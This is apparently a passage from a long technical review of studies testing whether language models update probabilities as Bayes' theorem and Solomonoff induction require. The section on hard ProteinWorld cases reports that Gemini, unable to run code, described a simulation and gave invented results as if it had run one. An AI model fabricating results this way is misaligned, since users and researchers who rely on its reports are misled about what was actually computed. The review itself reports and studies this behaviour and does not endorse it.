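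The answers were close to what Bayes' theorem requires. But both models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the expected update infinite and 100% the only coherent posterior. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it gave these percentages first, while the median was 95% when it gave the posterior first. A posterior of 95% is sensible, but it conflicts with the 0% that Claude gave afterwards.

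### Favorite authors

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues ran the test on base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no chat training. They read the probabilities directly from the models' predictions. In one example, the two hypotheses are that a speaker's favorite author is Jane Austen and that it is William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker likes to read "social observers".

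- The prior is the probability of each name after "My favourite author is".
- The likelihood is the probability of "social observers" after a sentence naming the author and the words "I prefer reading".
- The posterior is the probability of each name when the sentence about social observers comes first.

GPT-4o wrote the test material, which covered ten categories such as novelists and schools of philosophy. Each category had at least five names, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation openings. This gave 6,460 comparisons, each between two names. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates across all these comparisons, so it is 1 if the two always rise and fall in exact proportion.

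| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Falcon 3 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
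| Qwen2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

The coefficient rose with model size in every family, except between one pair of GPT-2 models. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.91. The coefficient also rose with scores on six standard benchmarks, and the relationship was statistically significant for four of them. Within the Pythia family, it seemed to rise with longer training, but that trend was not statistically significant.

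The slope is the average observed update per unit of expected update, and it should be 1. The largest Llama updated by only 0.46 bits for every bit implied by its own likelihoods. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but they found that the slope was lower for less probable evidence. Some of the evidence ran to dozens of words, and the probability of a long passage depends on many details of wording that have nothing to do with the author. These details add random noise to the expected updates, which lowers the slope. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because if the model updated correctly and independent noise were the only problem, the slope would be at least the square of the correlation, which is 0.55 for this Llama. The larger models therefore probably do update too little.

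Even a perfect predictor of text might not score 1. The likelihoods come from texts that name the author first, and the posteriors from texts that give the evidence first. People may write these two kinds of text for different reasons. For example, someone who has just named Austen has less need to add that they like social observers. As with the reversal curse, the two orders are different strings, and the axioms alone don't connect their probabilities. But these differences in how people write seem unlikely to explain why a quarter of the updates go in the wrong direction.

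### Why an error score gave the opposite trend

In an earlier version of the paper, Imran and colleagues reported that larger models were less consistent with Bayes' theorem. They scored each model by the average squared difference between its expected and observed updates. They offered several possible explanations at the time, including the reversal curse and token probabilities being a poor measure of belief.

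The score itself turned out to be the problem. Imagine a timid model and a bold one, each with four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Timid: expected | Timid: observed | Bold: expected | Bold: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | −2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 2 |

The timid model's updates have no relation to its likelihoods, so the correlation is 0, yet its average squared error is only 0.5. The bold model's updates are always in the right direction and proportional to the evidence, so its correlation is 1, but they are half as large as they should be, so its error is 2.5. In the extreme case, a model gives every token the same probability. Its likelihoods then imply no update and it makes none, so its error is zero. Larger models tend to make more confident predictions, which makes larger errors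 possible on this score.

Correlation has the opposite weakness, because the bold model gets a perfect correlation even though its probabilities move only half as far as they should. The slope corrects for this, and it also mostly rose with model size. The evidence therefore favors the later version, at least for base models with up to 15 billion parameters.

A 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and attributed this to the reversal curse. Imran and colleagues suspect that the study's error-based score also contributed. Their own test would have been just as susceptible to the reversal curse, yet their coefficient rose.

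### When breaking the rule improves the answer

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, a study from Apple, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured updates with the information processing gap. The idea goes back to a 1988 analysis by the statistician Arnold Zellner, who treated any method of updating as a machine that takes in a prior and a likelihood and puts out a new set of beliefs. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains that on Zellner's measure every method except Bayes' theorem loses information. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the stated posterior q and the posterior p that follows from the stated prior and likelihoods:

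gap = Σ q(h) log₂ [q(h) / p(h)], summing over the hypotheses h

For Model 2 in the cold example, q is (0.5, 0.5) and p is (2/3, 1/3), so the gap is 0.085 bits. The gap for Model 1 is zero.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of having a model take in evidence. With some, the model's updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others it seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updating. They take this as a sign that the models' probabilities describe the world poorly.

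When a model's likelihoods are wrong, an answer that violates Bayes' theorem can be more accurate than one that follows it. Suppose a patient has either a cold or an allergy, the prior probability of a cold is accurately set at 0.2, and a fever is twice as probable with a cold as with an allergy. The true probability of a cold, given a fever, is then 1/3. A model that assigns a ratio of 8 instead of 2 and applies Bayes' theorem exactly will answer 2/3. Another model that states the same ratio but answers 0.4 violates the theorem, yet its answer is closer to 1/3.

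| Answer | Gap from its own Bayesian posterior | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 1.25 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.21 bits | 0.93 bits |
| 1/3, the true probability | 0.33 bits | 0.92 bits |

The second model's probabilities are inconsistent, but its forecasts are nearly as accurate as possible. The same thing happens when pieces of evidence overlap. If three newspapers copy the same report, multiplying their three likelihood ratios exaggerates the strength of the evidence, so a model that updates less than their product implies will be closer to the truth.

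A direct answer might also rest on better information than the likelihoods do. People write more often about what a fever suggests than about what share of allergy sufferers have one, so a model may have learned the first more accurately. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* makes the related point that Bayesian inference is the best strategy for text like the training data, but generally not for unfamiliar prompts, because the model may not have learned the right hypothesis.

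Forcing a model to obey Bayes' theorem can therefore make its forecasts worse. Dragonevskiy found the same risk when making a model's answers to paraphrases agree. The inconsistency is still a flaw, because an ideal predictor would already have used what it knows about fevers to correct its likelihoods, and the two ways of obtaining the posterior would then agree.

### Contradictions between conversations

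Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of updating in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They first checked whether models gave coherent probabilities, using forecasting questions about politics, economics and technology from ForecastBench. Of the 30 scenarios, ten tested the negation rule, ten tested whether models ever gave a claim a higher probability than another claim it implies, and ten compared two wordings of the same claim.

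When each question was asked in its own conversation, the probabilities broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade Taiwan by September and an 88% chance that it would not.

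Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness. Noise therefore probably explains some of the violations, but it can't easily explain a total of 123%.

When all the questions in a scenario were in one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in only three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, in one. This matches what Andrews and Sarkar found when they put all their stock questions in one prompt. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts between conversations. A model that has just answered 35% can get 65% for the opposite question by subtraction, so consistency within a conversation is not evidence that the 35% was a stable belief.

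### Guessing animals and classifying proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two games. In the first, the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The candidates start out equally probable, and after each answer the model rates how well each one fits all the answers so far. The researchers also ask the model, for each animal and each question separately, how probable the given answer is. Bayes' theorem says how these should combine:

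P(animal | answers) ∝ P(answer 1 | animal) × P(answer 2 | animal) × …

Suppose the answers are that the animal swims and has fur. If the model gives these answers probabilities of 1 and 1 for an otter, and 1 and 0.2 for a penguin, then the otter should have a probability of 1/1.2, or 0.83, provided the two animals are the only candidates and were equally likely at the start. This game tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, since all the likelihoods come from the model.

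The formula assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is known, which is false if the model is unsure of facts about that animal. Suppose the model gives an obscure lizard a 50% chance of living in Africa, and the player has asked both whether the animal lives in Africa and whether it lives in Africa or Asia. Both answers depend on whether the lizard lives in Africa, so multiplying their probabilities counts that uncertainty twice. Some of the measured inconsistency in this game may therefore come from the formula rather than the model.

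The second game, ProteinWorld, avoids this problem by supplying every number. Each of its five worlds has eight invented proteins and six laboratory tests, with made-up names so that no model could have read about them. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of each protein's properties and the results so far, and the model has to give a probability for each protein. These probabilities have an exact answer, so the game tests whether the model can calculate it.

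Five open models played both games without writing out any reasoning, and all of them drifted far from the Bayesian answers after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, the probability they gave the true animal or protein was on average more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or tests. In the protein game, the weaker models did hardly better than guessing, while the better ones often picked the right protein but gave it the wrong probability.

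In one example with four proteins, a single measurement was about 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and it ruled out the other two. The exact posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 and 0.357. Its log-odds shifted by 0.85 bits, when the evidence called for a shift of 4.9 bits.

With reasoning switched on, the same model gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033. It listed the means and variances from the prompt, calculated the probability density of the measurement for each protein, multiplied each density by the prior and rescaled the results. All three reasoning models came close to the exact posterior regardless of how many test results they had. The remaining errors occurred when a model made an arithmetic mistake or ran out of tokens before finishing. The models also used thousands of tokens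 rechecking answers that were already right.

Reasoning helped less with the animals, where the model has to supply the likelihoods itself. But it still reduced the inconsistency of all three models, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

### Proteins that no formula can solve

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the proteins' properties depend on one another in complicated ways, so the likelihood of a test result is an integral with no exact solution. A standard way to estimate it is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random examples of each protein and averages the probability of the result over them. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one such case.

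| Protein | Reference answer | With code | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini correctly identified that the integral had no exact solution and that simulation was the right method. It could not run a simulation, but it described one anyway and reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it used the average properties of each protein and ruled out two of the four. This is a serious mistake in a long investigation, because a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes later. Gemma-4-31B could not run a simulation either, but it did not invent one.

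When Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. Its results differed slightly from the reference, by about as much as random sampling would produce, since the reference was also a simulation. Over the full set of games, Gemini with code performed about as well as the Bayesian program.

In many research systems, a language model supplies only individual likelihoods, and ordinary software does the updating. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt one of these systems, BED-LLM, for the animal game. Three current reasoning models guessed the animals about as well when told to carry out the whole procedure themselves.

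### Using Bayes' theorem and being Bayesian

*Everything Is Prediction* describes a kind of Bayesian prediction in which the network updates internally each time it predicts a token, without being asked to. Reasoning does not by itself make a model a Bayesian predictor in this sense, and the tests of the martingale property showed that models match this ideal only partly.

When a model writes out Bayes' theorem, its token probabilities are predictions of how a correct calculation continues. The posterior is a number in the resulting text, not one of those probabilities. The invented simulation shows the difference, because Gemini wrote what a successful calculation would look like without calculating anything.

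One could reply that only the output matters. A predictor is defined by the probabilities it gives, however it arrives at them, and the usual way to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is also to run programs. The probability of a final answer after reasoning is itself a sum over everything the model might have written first:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) P(answer | question, reasoning)

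If this sum puts nearly all its weight on "0.967", the model gives the Bayesian answer when it reasons first. Its worse answer without reasoning is a response to a different prompt, so the two answers don't conflict as probabilities of text.

This reply works for a single question, but a calculation changes only the number that someone asked for, whereas a Bayesian predictor's hypotheses affect all its predictions. After the measurement described above, an ideal predictor would also change what it expects from the next test. Xylocorein averages 0.24 on a property called fold elasticity, and Nebulase averages −0.59. With weights of 0.967 and 0.033, the ideal prediction is 0.22. With the weights Gemma gave without reasoning, 0.643 and 0.357, the prediction would be −0.05. To test whether a calculated posterior affects the model's other predictions, one could have the model write it down and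 then predict the next result immediately, without further calculation.

On current evidence, a model that works through Bayes' theorem in writing seems better described as using a tool. The same network fails without the written steps, gives inconsistent answers from one conversation to the next, and does best when someone else supplies the hypotheses and likelihoods. This may not matter much to a scientist who needs the posterior, as long as the model does the calculation when one is needed and uses the right inputs. Potash's results suggest that getting the inputs right is harder, since longer reasoning did not close the gaps when prompts described reliability only in words.

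### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Training can also target the direct predictions. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, an early attempt, Betz and Richardson (2023) took small T5 models with inconsistent degrees of belief and trained them further on text they had generated themselves. The models' beliefs gradually became coherent.

Google researchers and their colleagues instead had models imitate a Bayesian program, a method they call Bayesian teaching (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*). In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user may like high or low values of each feature, strongly or weakly, or not care. The model recommends a flight each round and then learns which one the user chose, so it can gradually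 work out the user's preferences.

The Bayesian program keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences and updates it after each choice. It reached 81% accuracy by the last round. Ordinary language models did much worse and often stopped improving after the first round. People improved more than most models, but also fell short of the program.

The researchers then fine-tuned models in two ways. In oracle teaching, the models learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In Bayesian teaching, they learned from the program's best guesses, including its wrong ones. Both methods helped, but Bayesian teaching was consistently better. Models trained with it made the same recommendation as the program about 80% of the time, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping.

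Models learn better from the Bayesian program's recommendations, some of which are wrong, than from the oracle's correct ones. Suppose that after one round, the evidence gives the three flights probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the right choice. The oracle recommends the first flight in only half of such cases, based on information the model doesn't have. The Bayesian program recommends it every time, so each example shows the best guess without that noise.

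With unlimited data, oracle teaching should do as well as Bayesian teaching. If the Bayesian mixture gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, oracle teaching leads to those same probabilities, because it minimizes log loss on the users' actual choices. Bayesian teaching leads to 1, 0 and 0, because it imitates the program's best guesses. Its advantage therefore probably comes from limited training, and it should make models overconfident.

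### Beliefs inside the trained models

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. Their main tests used the original Gemma-2-9B, a version trained on the oracle's recommendations and a version trained on the Bayesian program's. The fine-tuned models put more probability on their top-ranked flight than the Bayesian program did.

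The researchers first compared the models' recommendations with the program's. The Bayesian-trained model agreed with the program 84% of the time, the oracle-trained model 69%, and the original model about a third, the rate expected by chance. This comparison favors the Bayesian-trained model because it was trained on the program's recommendations, but the two trained models also made different mistakes. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. For the oracle-trained model, the figures were 48% and 26%. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model.

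The researchers then looked for the user's preferences in the models' internal activations. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, recovered much of the program's probability distribution from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, and more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. It recovered almost nothing from the original model.

A probe may find a belief that does not affect the model's answers. To test for this, the researchers altered the activations to represent a different preference, such as a strong liking for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. A model whose answers did not depend on the new belief would score about 0.5.

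| Test | Oracle-trained | Bayesian-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Score after a change to its belief | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Score with the other model's version of the belief | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Agreement when exact formulas use its decoded beliefs | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations followed the altered belief fairly well, while the oracle-trained model's barely did. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Swapping the two models' beliefs helped the oracle-trained model and hurt the Bayesian-trained one, so part of the difference comes from the beliefs themselves.

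For the last row, the researchers calculated the exact best recommendation from the beliefs the probe had found. This improved on the Bayesian-trained model's own recommendations by only 2 percentage points, compared with 9 for the oracle-trained model. The Bayesian-trained model therefore chooses about as well as it could given what it seems to believe about the user, which is what the paper's title refers to.

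Tsvilodub and colleagues still don't consider the model a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Changing the belief at a single place in the network had no effect, so they had to change it in eight layers across dozens of tokens. The model's recommendations also weren't closer to the program's when the decoded belief was more accurate. To see how the model combines evidence, they blocked some of the connections between rounds. Agreement fell to 68% when the model could only gather all the evidence at the end, and to 56% when it could only update round by round. Both methods are equivalent under Bayes' theorem, but this model seems to rely more on gathering the evidence at the end.

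All the tasks in this line of work involve predicting someone's choices from their earlier ones. Running the log-odds test on the fine-tuned models with questions about illness or elections would show whether they have learned to revise beliefs in general or only to infer a customer's tastes.

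## Do the inconsistencies come from the data, the architecture or limited training?

A model may fail a coherence test because it imitates inconsistent text, because its architecture or training objective makes some predictions hard to learn, or because it needs more training or more time to compute its answer. Several of these causes can contribute to the same failure, but each has different testable consequences.

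### What each explanation predicts

If the inconsistencies come from the data, a perfect predictor of the same text also fails the test, like the predictor that repeated the conflicting answers in the river survey. Better models should then keep failing, because the inconsistencies are part of what they are learning to predict.

If the architecture or the objective causes the failure, changing it while keeping the data the same should remove the failure. For example, hiding words at random during training removed the reversal curse in artificial tests.

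If limited training or computation causes the inconsistencies, they should shrink as models grow, are trained on more data or reason for longer. Consistency with Bayes' theorem did improve with model size.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove a bound that separates some of these causes. They consider a network that learns from m sequences of length n and measure how much larger its squared prediction error is than that of the Bayesian mixture behind the data. Averaged over tasks and training sets,

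excess error ≤ representation error + optimization error + C × n × e^(−cm)

The representation error is the divergence from the mixture that remains even with the best possible weights, so it comes from the architecture. The optimization error arises when training stops short of the best fit to the data. The last term comes from having too few sequences, and its constants C and c depend on the data source and n. Inconsistencies in the text do not add to the excess error, because the mixture reproduces them.

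Comparing models of different sizes can give misleading results. The gap between forward and backward prediction grew with model size, even though a perfect predictor would have no gap. A tiny network may learn too little for a difference to appear, and the gap may close only at sizes that nobody has tested. A larger network can also represent more functions, so an improvement with size could come from a better architecture or from better training.

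### Networks that match the ideal

The clearest evidence comes from experiments on artificial data, where researchers can calculate the Bayesian answer. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, a coin's bias changed at unknown times. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one item at a time, came within about 0.01 nats of the exact predictor's total loss over 256 flips. A network trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as an exact predictor with the wrong prior would.

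In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They compared five architectures in three sizes, training each network on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. They began with sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. Context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian prediction for these sequences. On 6,000 new sequences, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched context tree weighting.

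They then generated data from random programs in a language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and the networks saw only its output. With unlimited training and ever looser limits on the programs, the best predictor of such outputs approaches a normalized version of Solomonoff's predictor.

Nobody can calculate the ideal loss here, so the researchers used an upper limit. If a known program of 30 bits prints a sequence, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 30 bits on it. The networks' average loss was below this limit even though they never saw the programs, and larger networks had lower losses. But the limit is loose because many other programs may print the same output, so a loss below it doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

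When the researchers tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed badly, while the LSTMs' predictions got worse only gradually. Context tree weighting works at any length. Genewein and colleagues suspect the transformers' position encoding, which had never represented positions beyond 256 during training. Young and Witbrock suggest that encoding the distance between symbols instead might have helped. If so, both the architecture and the training data contributed, because training on longer sequences would also have exposed the transformers to the later positions.

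These experiments show that transformers can make Bayesian predictions from a prompt, so the architecture doesn't make the drift that Falck and colleagues found on coin flips inevitable. But the successful networks trained on millions of sequences like those in the test, whereas ordinary text rarely contains long lists of coin flips.

The experiments also provide little evidence about facts learned during training. The theorem that minimizing log loss leads to the Bayesian mixture assumes unlimited training data, which would already show how often every sentence follows every other. It doesn't cover what a network should conclude from a few documents containing "A is B". A transformer can therefore be nearly perfect on these tests and still have the reversal curse.

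### Text models on program outputs

GPT-2 models, which OpenAI trained only on web text, predict the outputs of random programs fairly well. An informal test gave them 10,000 outputs, written as zeros and ones separated by commas, and scored only their relative probabilities for those two digits. They easily beat statistical models that predict each bit from the last few, even though those models had been trained on 10,000 other outputs. A transformer trained on program outputs did best by a small margin, with about a tenth of the training steps that Grau-Moya and colleagues used.

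Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences. This is weak evidence against the idea that text models approach Solomonoff induction as they grow, because it comes from one old family of models. Getting better at predicting web pages also doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting random programs.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tested 26 versions of newer models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digits produced by a known set of 177,591 programs. It compared the models with a counting rule that adds half to the count of each symbol. A Bayesian mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.10 has a total log loss at most log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits higher than the rule's, however long the sequence.

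No model stayed within that limit. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting rule, the median 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits. Over 256 symbols, the three best models' deficits settled at 7 to 13 bits, while other models' deficits kept growing.

For the three best models, this result is compatible with a Bayesian mixture. A deficit of 7 bits corresponds to an initial weight of 1/128 for the counting rule, and 13 bits to 1/8,192. A sensible predictor of web text might start with weights that low. The deficits that kept growing are harder to reconcile with a Bayesian mixture, because a fixed initial weight limits the total deficit. The models also gave probability to continuations that none of the programs produces. A predictor of web text should do this at first, since words can follow a row of digits on a web page, but it should learn to stop after seeing a long enough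 sequence.

Zenil and colleagues found no evidence that larger size or chat training moved models toward a mixture weighted by program length. But they tested compressed copies of the models, with 1.9 to 8.5 bits per weight, and heavy compression can damage predictions.

### Useful departures from the training mixture

A network can predict better by departing from the Bayesian mixture over its training tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each prompt listed inputs and noisy outputs of a hidden rule, and the model had to predict the next output. They drew the rules from a fixed pool and varied the pool's size across models.

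When the pool of training rules was small, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian predictor that considers only those rules, and it failed on new ones. Above a threshold number of rules, it behaved like ridge regression, the Bayesian method for a prior that covers all possible linear rules, and it could solve problems with rules it had never seen. An exact Bayesian predictor for the pool would have done slightly better on the training tasks and worse on new ones.

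Large models may generalize for a similar reason, since internet text contains a huge variety of tasks. But nobody can count those tasks, and ordinary language has no obvious equivalent to the set of all possible rules in linear regression.

*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* reports that, in small-scale experiments with prompts unlike the training data, transformers were less likely than Bayesian inference to settle on a single hypothesis. The rain diary shows why this can help. Suppose the predictor's only hypotheses are the wet town, with a 0.8 chance of rain, and the dry town, with 0.2, but the diary comes from a town where it rains on 60% of days. After 60 rainy days and 40 sunny ones, the odds in favor of the wet town are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. The Bayesian prediction is therefore almost exactly 0.8, although the true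 chance is 0.6.

A more cautious rule might count each day as a twentieth of a day's evidence. The odds would then be 4 to 1, and the prediction would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The rule's expected log loss would be 0.99 bits per day, compared with 1.12 bits for the strict Bayesian.

In the same experiments, transformers could combine parts of different training tasks even when Bayes' theorem left the prediction undefined. Suppose every training text is either English in lowercase or French in capitals, and the prompt is English in capitals. The prompt has zero probability under either hypothesis about the text, so applying the theorem means dividing zero by zero. A transformer might still continue the text in capitalized English.

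The paper concludes that no generalized form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain such behavior. A Bayesian predictor with broader hypotheses could produce it, since Solomonoff's predictor includes among its hypotheses a program that writes English in capitals. The results therefore do not show whether a model trained on internet text acts like a Bayesian with a broader prior or uses some other method.

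### Good on average, bad in rare cases

Limited training can leave large failures in rare situations even when a model's average loss is nearly ideal. Li and Teng prove this with a simple construction. Suppose that one binary sequence in a thousand starts with a certain opening, after which every bit is predictable. An otherwise perfect model replaces its next 1,000 predictions in those sequences with coin flips. Each coin flip costs 1 bit, so the average cost over all sequences is

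1/1000 × 1000 × 1 bit = 1 bit

On the rare sequences, the model loses 1,000 bits. The ideal mixture, which starts with a weight of 1/1000 on them, loses at most about 10 bits. A developer who looked only at the average loss would hardly notice the difference.

The largest possible penalty is proportional to the model's average excess loss divided by the task's weight. When performance is averaged over tasks in proportion to their weights, the penalty depends only on the excess loss. In the example, if the predictable sequences made up a tenth of the training data, an average excess loss of 1 bit would allow only ten coin-flip predictions.

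Many coherence tests use prompts that are rare in ordinary text, such as 100 coin flips or the same question repeated 50 times. A model can therefore fail them badly and still have an excellent average loss. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they occur in any particular model. It also suggests that training on more text of the relevant kind could reduce them. Fine-tuning on similar data did bring a small GPT-3 closer to the martingale property.

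### Fifteen authors who disagree

Betz and Richardson controlled the training text completely. They created 60 collections, each with 100,000 short texts by 15 simulated authors. Every author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 objects and wrote statements such as "a ranks below b". The authors shared between 5% and 75% of the ranking and could disagree about the rest. The researchers trained a T5 model from scratch on each collection. They then hid the relation in a statement and treated the model's probability for "below" as its degree of belief.

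Every text was consistent, but the models' beliefs were not. The probabilities of "below" and "above" added up to about 1, as they should. However, the models broke the product rule, and changing the order of earlier statements changed their answers. Some models also failed more than 15% of the tests of transitivity, which required

P(a below c) ≥ P(a below b) × P(b below c)

A perfect predictor of these texts might fail the transitivity test too. Suppose three authors are equally likely to be writing.

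| Author | Ranking, lowest first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |

Two of the three rankings put a below b, and two put b below c, but only one puts a below c. The perfect predictor therefore gives "a below c" a probability of 1/3, while the test requires at least 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Its probabilities are still coherent, because they are an average over consistent rankings. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the test's requirement is not a rule of probability, and they attribute the models' inconsistency to combining the judgments of authors who disagree.

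The data are a less convincing explanation for the broken product rule, since averaging over authors preserves the rule. Some dependence on order could still come from the texts, which often put premises before conclusions. Because the authors are simulated, researchers should be able to build an exact predictor and measure how much of each failure it also shows.

The models then trained for 300 more steps on a mix of ten sentences they had written for every four original ones. This reduced order effects, failures of transitivity and violations of the product rule. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from its own writing, so the improvement suggests that the first round of training hadn't drawn out all the consequences of what the models had learned. But the extra training may also have turned a model that imitated 15 authors into one with a single view, which would make it more consistent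 but worse at predicting the original texts.

Finally, the researchers introduced a fact that contradicted something all the authors believed. When the models kept training on their own text, they accepted the fact and adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. When they were instead trained on the fact together with a record of their earlier beliefs, violations of transitivity more than quadrupled. The experiment shows that consistent documents aren't enough to produce consistent beliefs. But because the models were small and trained on only one relation, it can't show how much of a chatbot's inconsistency comes from disagreements in its training text.

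### Are transformers approximate Solomonoff predictors?

Young and Witbrock propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method. If they are right, inconsistencies are approximation errors, and better models should have fewer of them.

Their argument starts with the fact that neural networks can in principle carry out any computation. A recurrent network needs only 1,058 neurons to imitate a universal Turing machine. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task almost as well by themselves. Training might then resemble Solomonoff induction in starting with many programs and giving more weight to those that predict well.

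Young and Witbrock also list evidence against their proposal. Transformers generalize worse on tasks that need more flexible forms of memory. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, which restricts the programs they can imitate. A network that averages many programs may also fail to keep the programs' memories separate. They also cite the transformers' failure on long sequences in the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues. They therefore suggest that transformers may instead be Bayesian mixtures of simpler machines with a fixed amount of memory.

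The ability to carry out any computation is only weak evidence for the theory, because it doesn't show that training finds the right programs or gives them the right weights. Chedid similarly argues that, under certain assumptions, attention computes the average of an unknown quantity, weighted by Bayesian probabilities, but that this average may not be enough to predict the next token. If the quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average is 1, the same as if it were certain to be 1. A later part of the network that receives only the average can't distinguish these cases, although they may require different predictions.

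Wan and Mei (2025) argue mathematically in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training approximates Solomonoff's prior. A language model can compress a text x to about −log₂ P(x) bits, so the compressed text and a decoder form a program that prints x. Wan and Mei add up the weights of these programs. The total rises as training lowers the model's loss, but it can't exceed Solomonoff's M(x), which includes all programs.

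A rising lower bound may still be far below the true value. If M(x) is 2^(−100) and training raises the bound from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−900), the bound is still too small by a factor of 2^800. Wan and Mei also build the trained model into the universal machine, so its billions of parameters add nothing to the length of the programs. This is the freedom in choosing a machine that Sterkenburg criticized. The same construction would work for a table of letter frequencies, whose loss also falls with training. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of the argument explicitly rests on the assumption that the constructed prior is already close to Solomonoff's.

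Wan and Mei's experiments test a method for choosing the worked examples in a prompt. In all 12 comparisons, accuracy was higher when the prompt used examples on which the model had been least confident of the right answer than when it used those on which the model had been most confident. The gain ranged from 0.1 to 13 percentage points. Many theories of learning predict that surprising examples teach more, so this result doesn't test the approximation.

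Better support comes from a study, cited by Genewein and colleagues, of how well a language model compresses unfamiliar data. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind trained only on text, compressed patches of images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG, and speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. A model that had only memorized patterns of words could hardly do this. But these figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the one gigabyte of data it compressed. Genewein and colleagues consider large models among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. They also accept that models still fall short of it, because their context windows are limited and human text doesn't cover the outputs of all programs.

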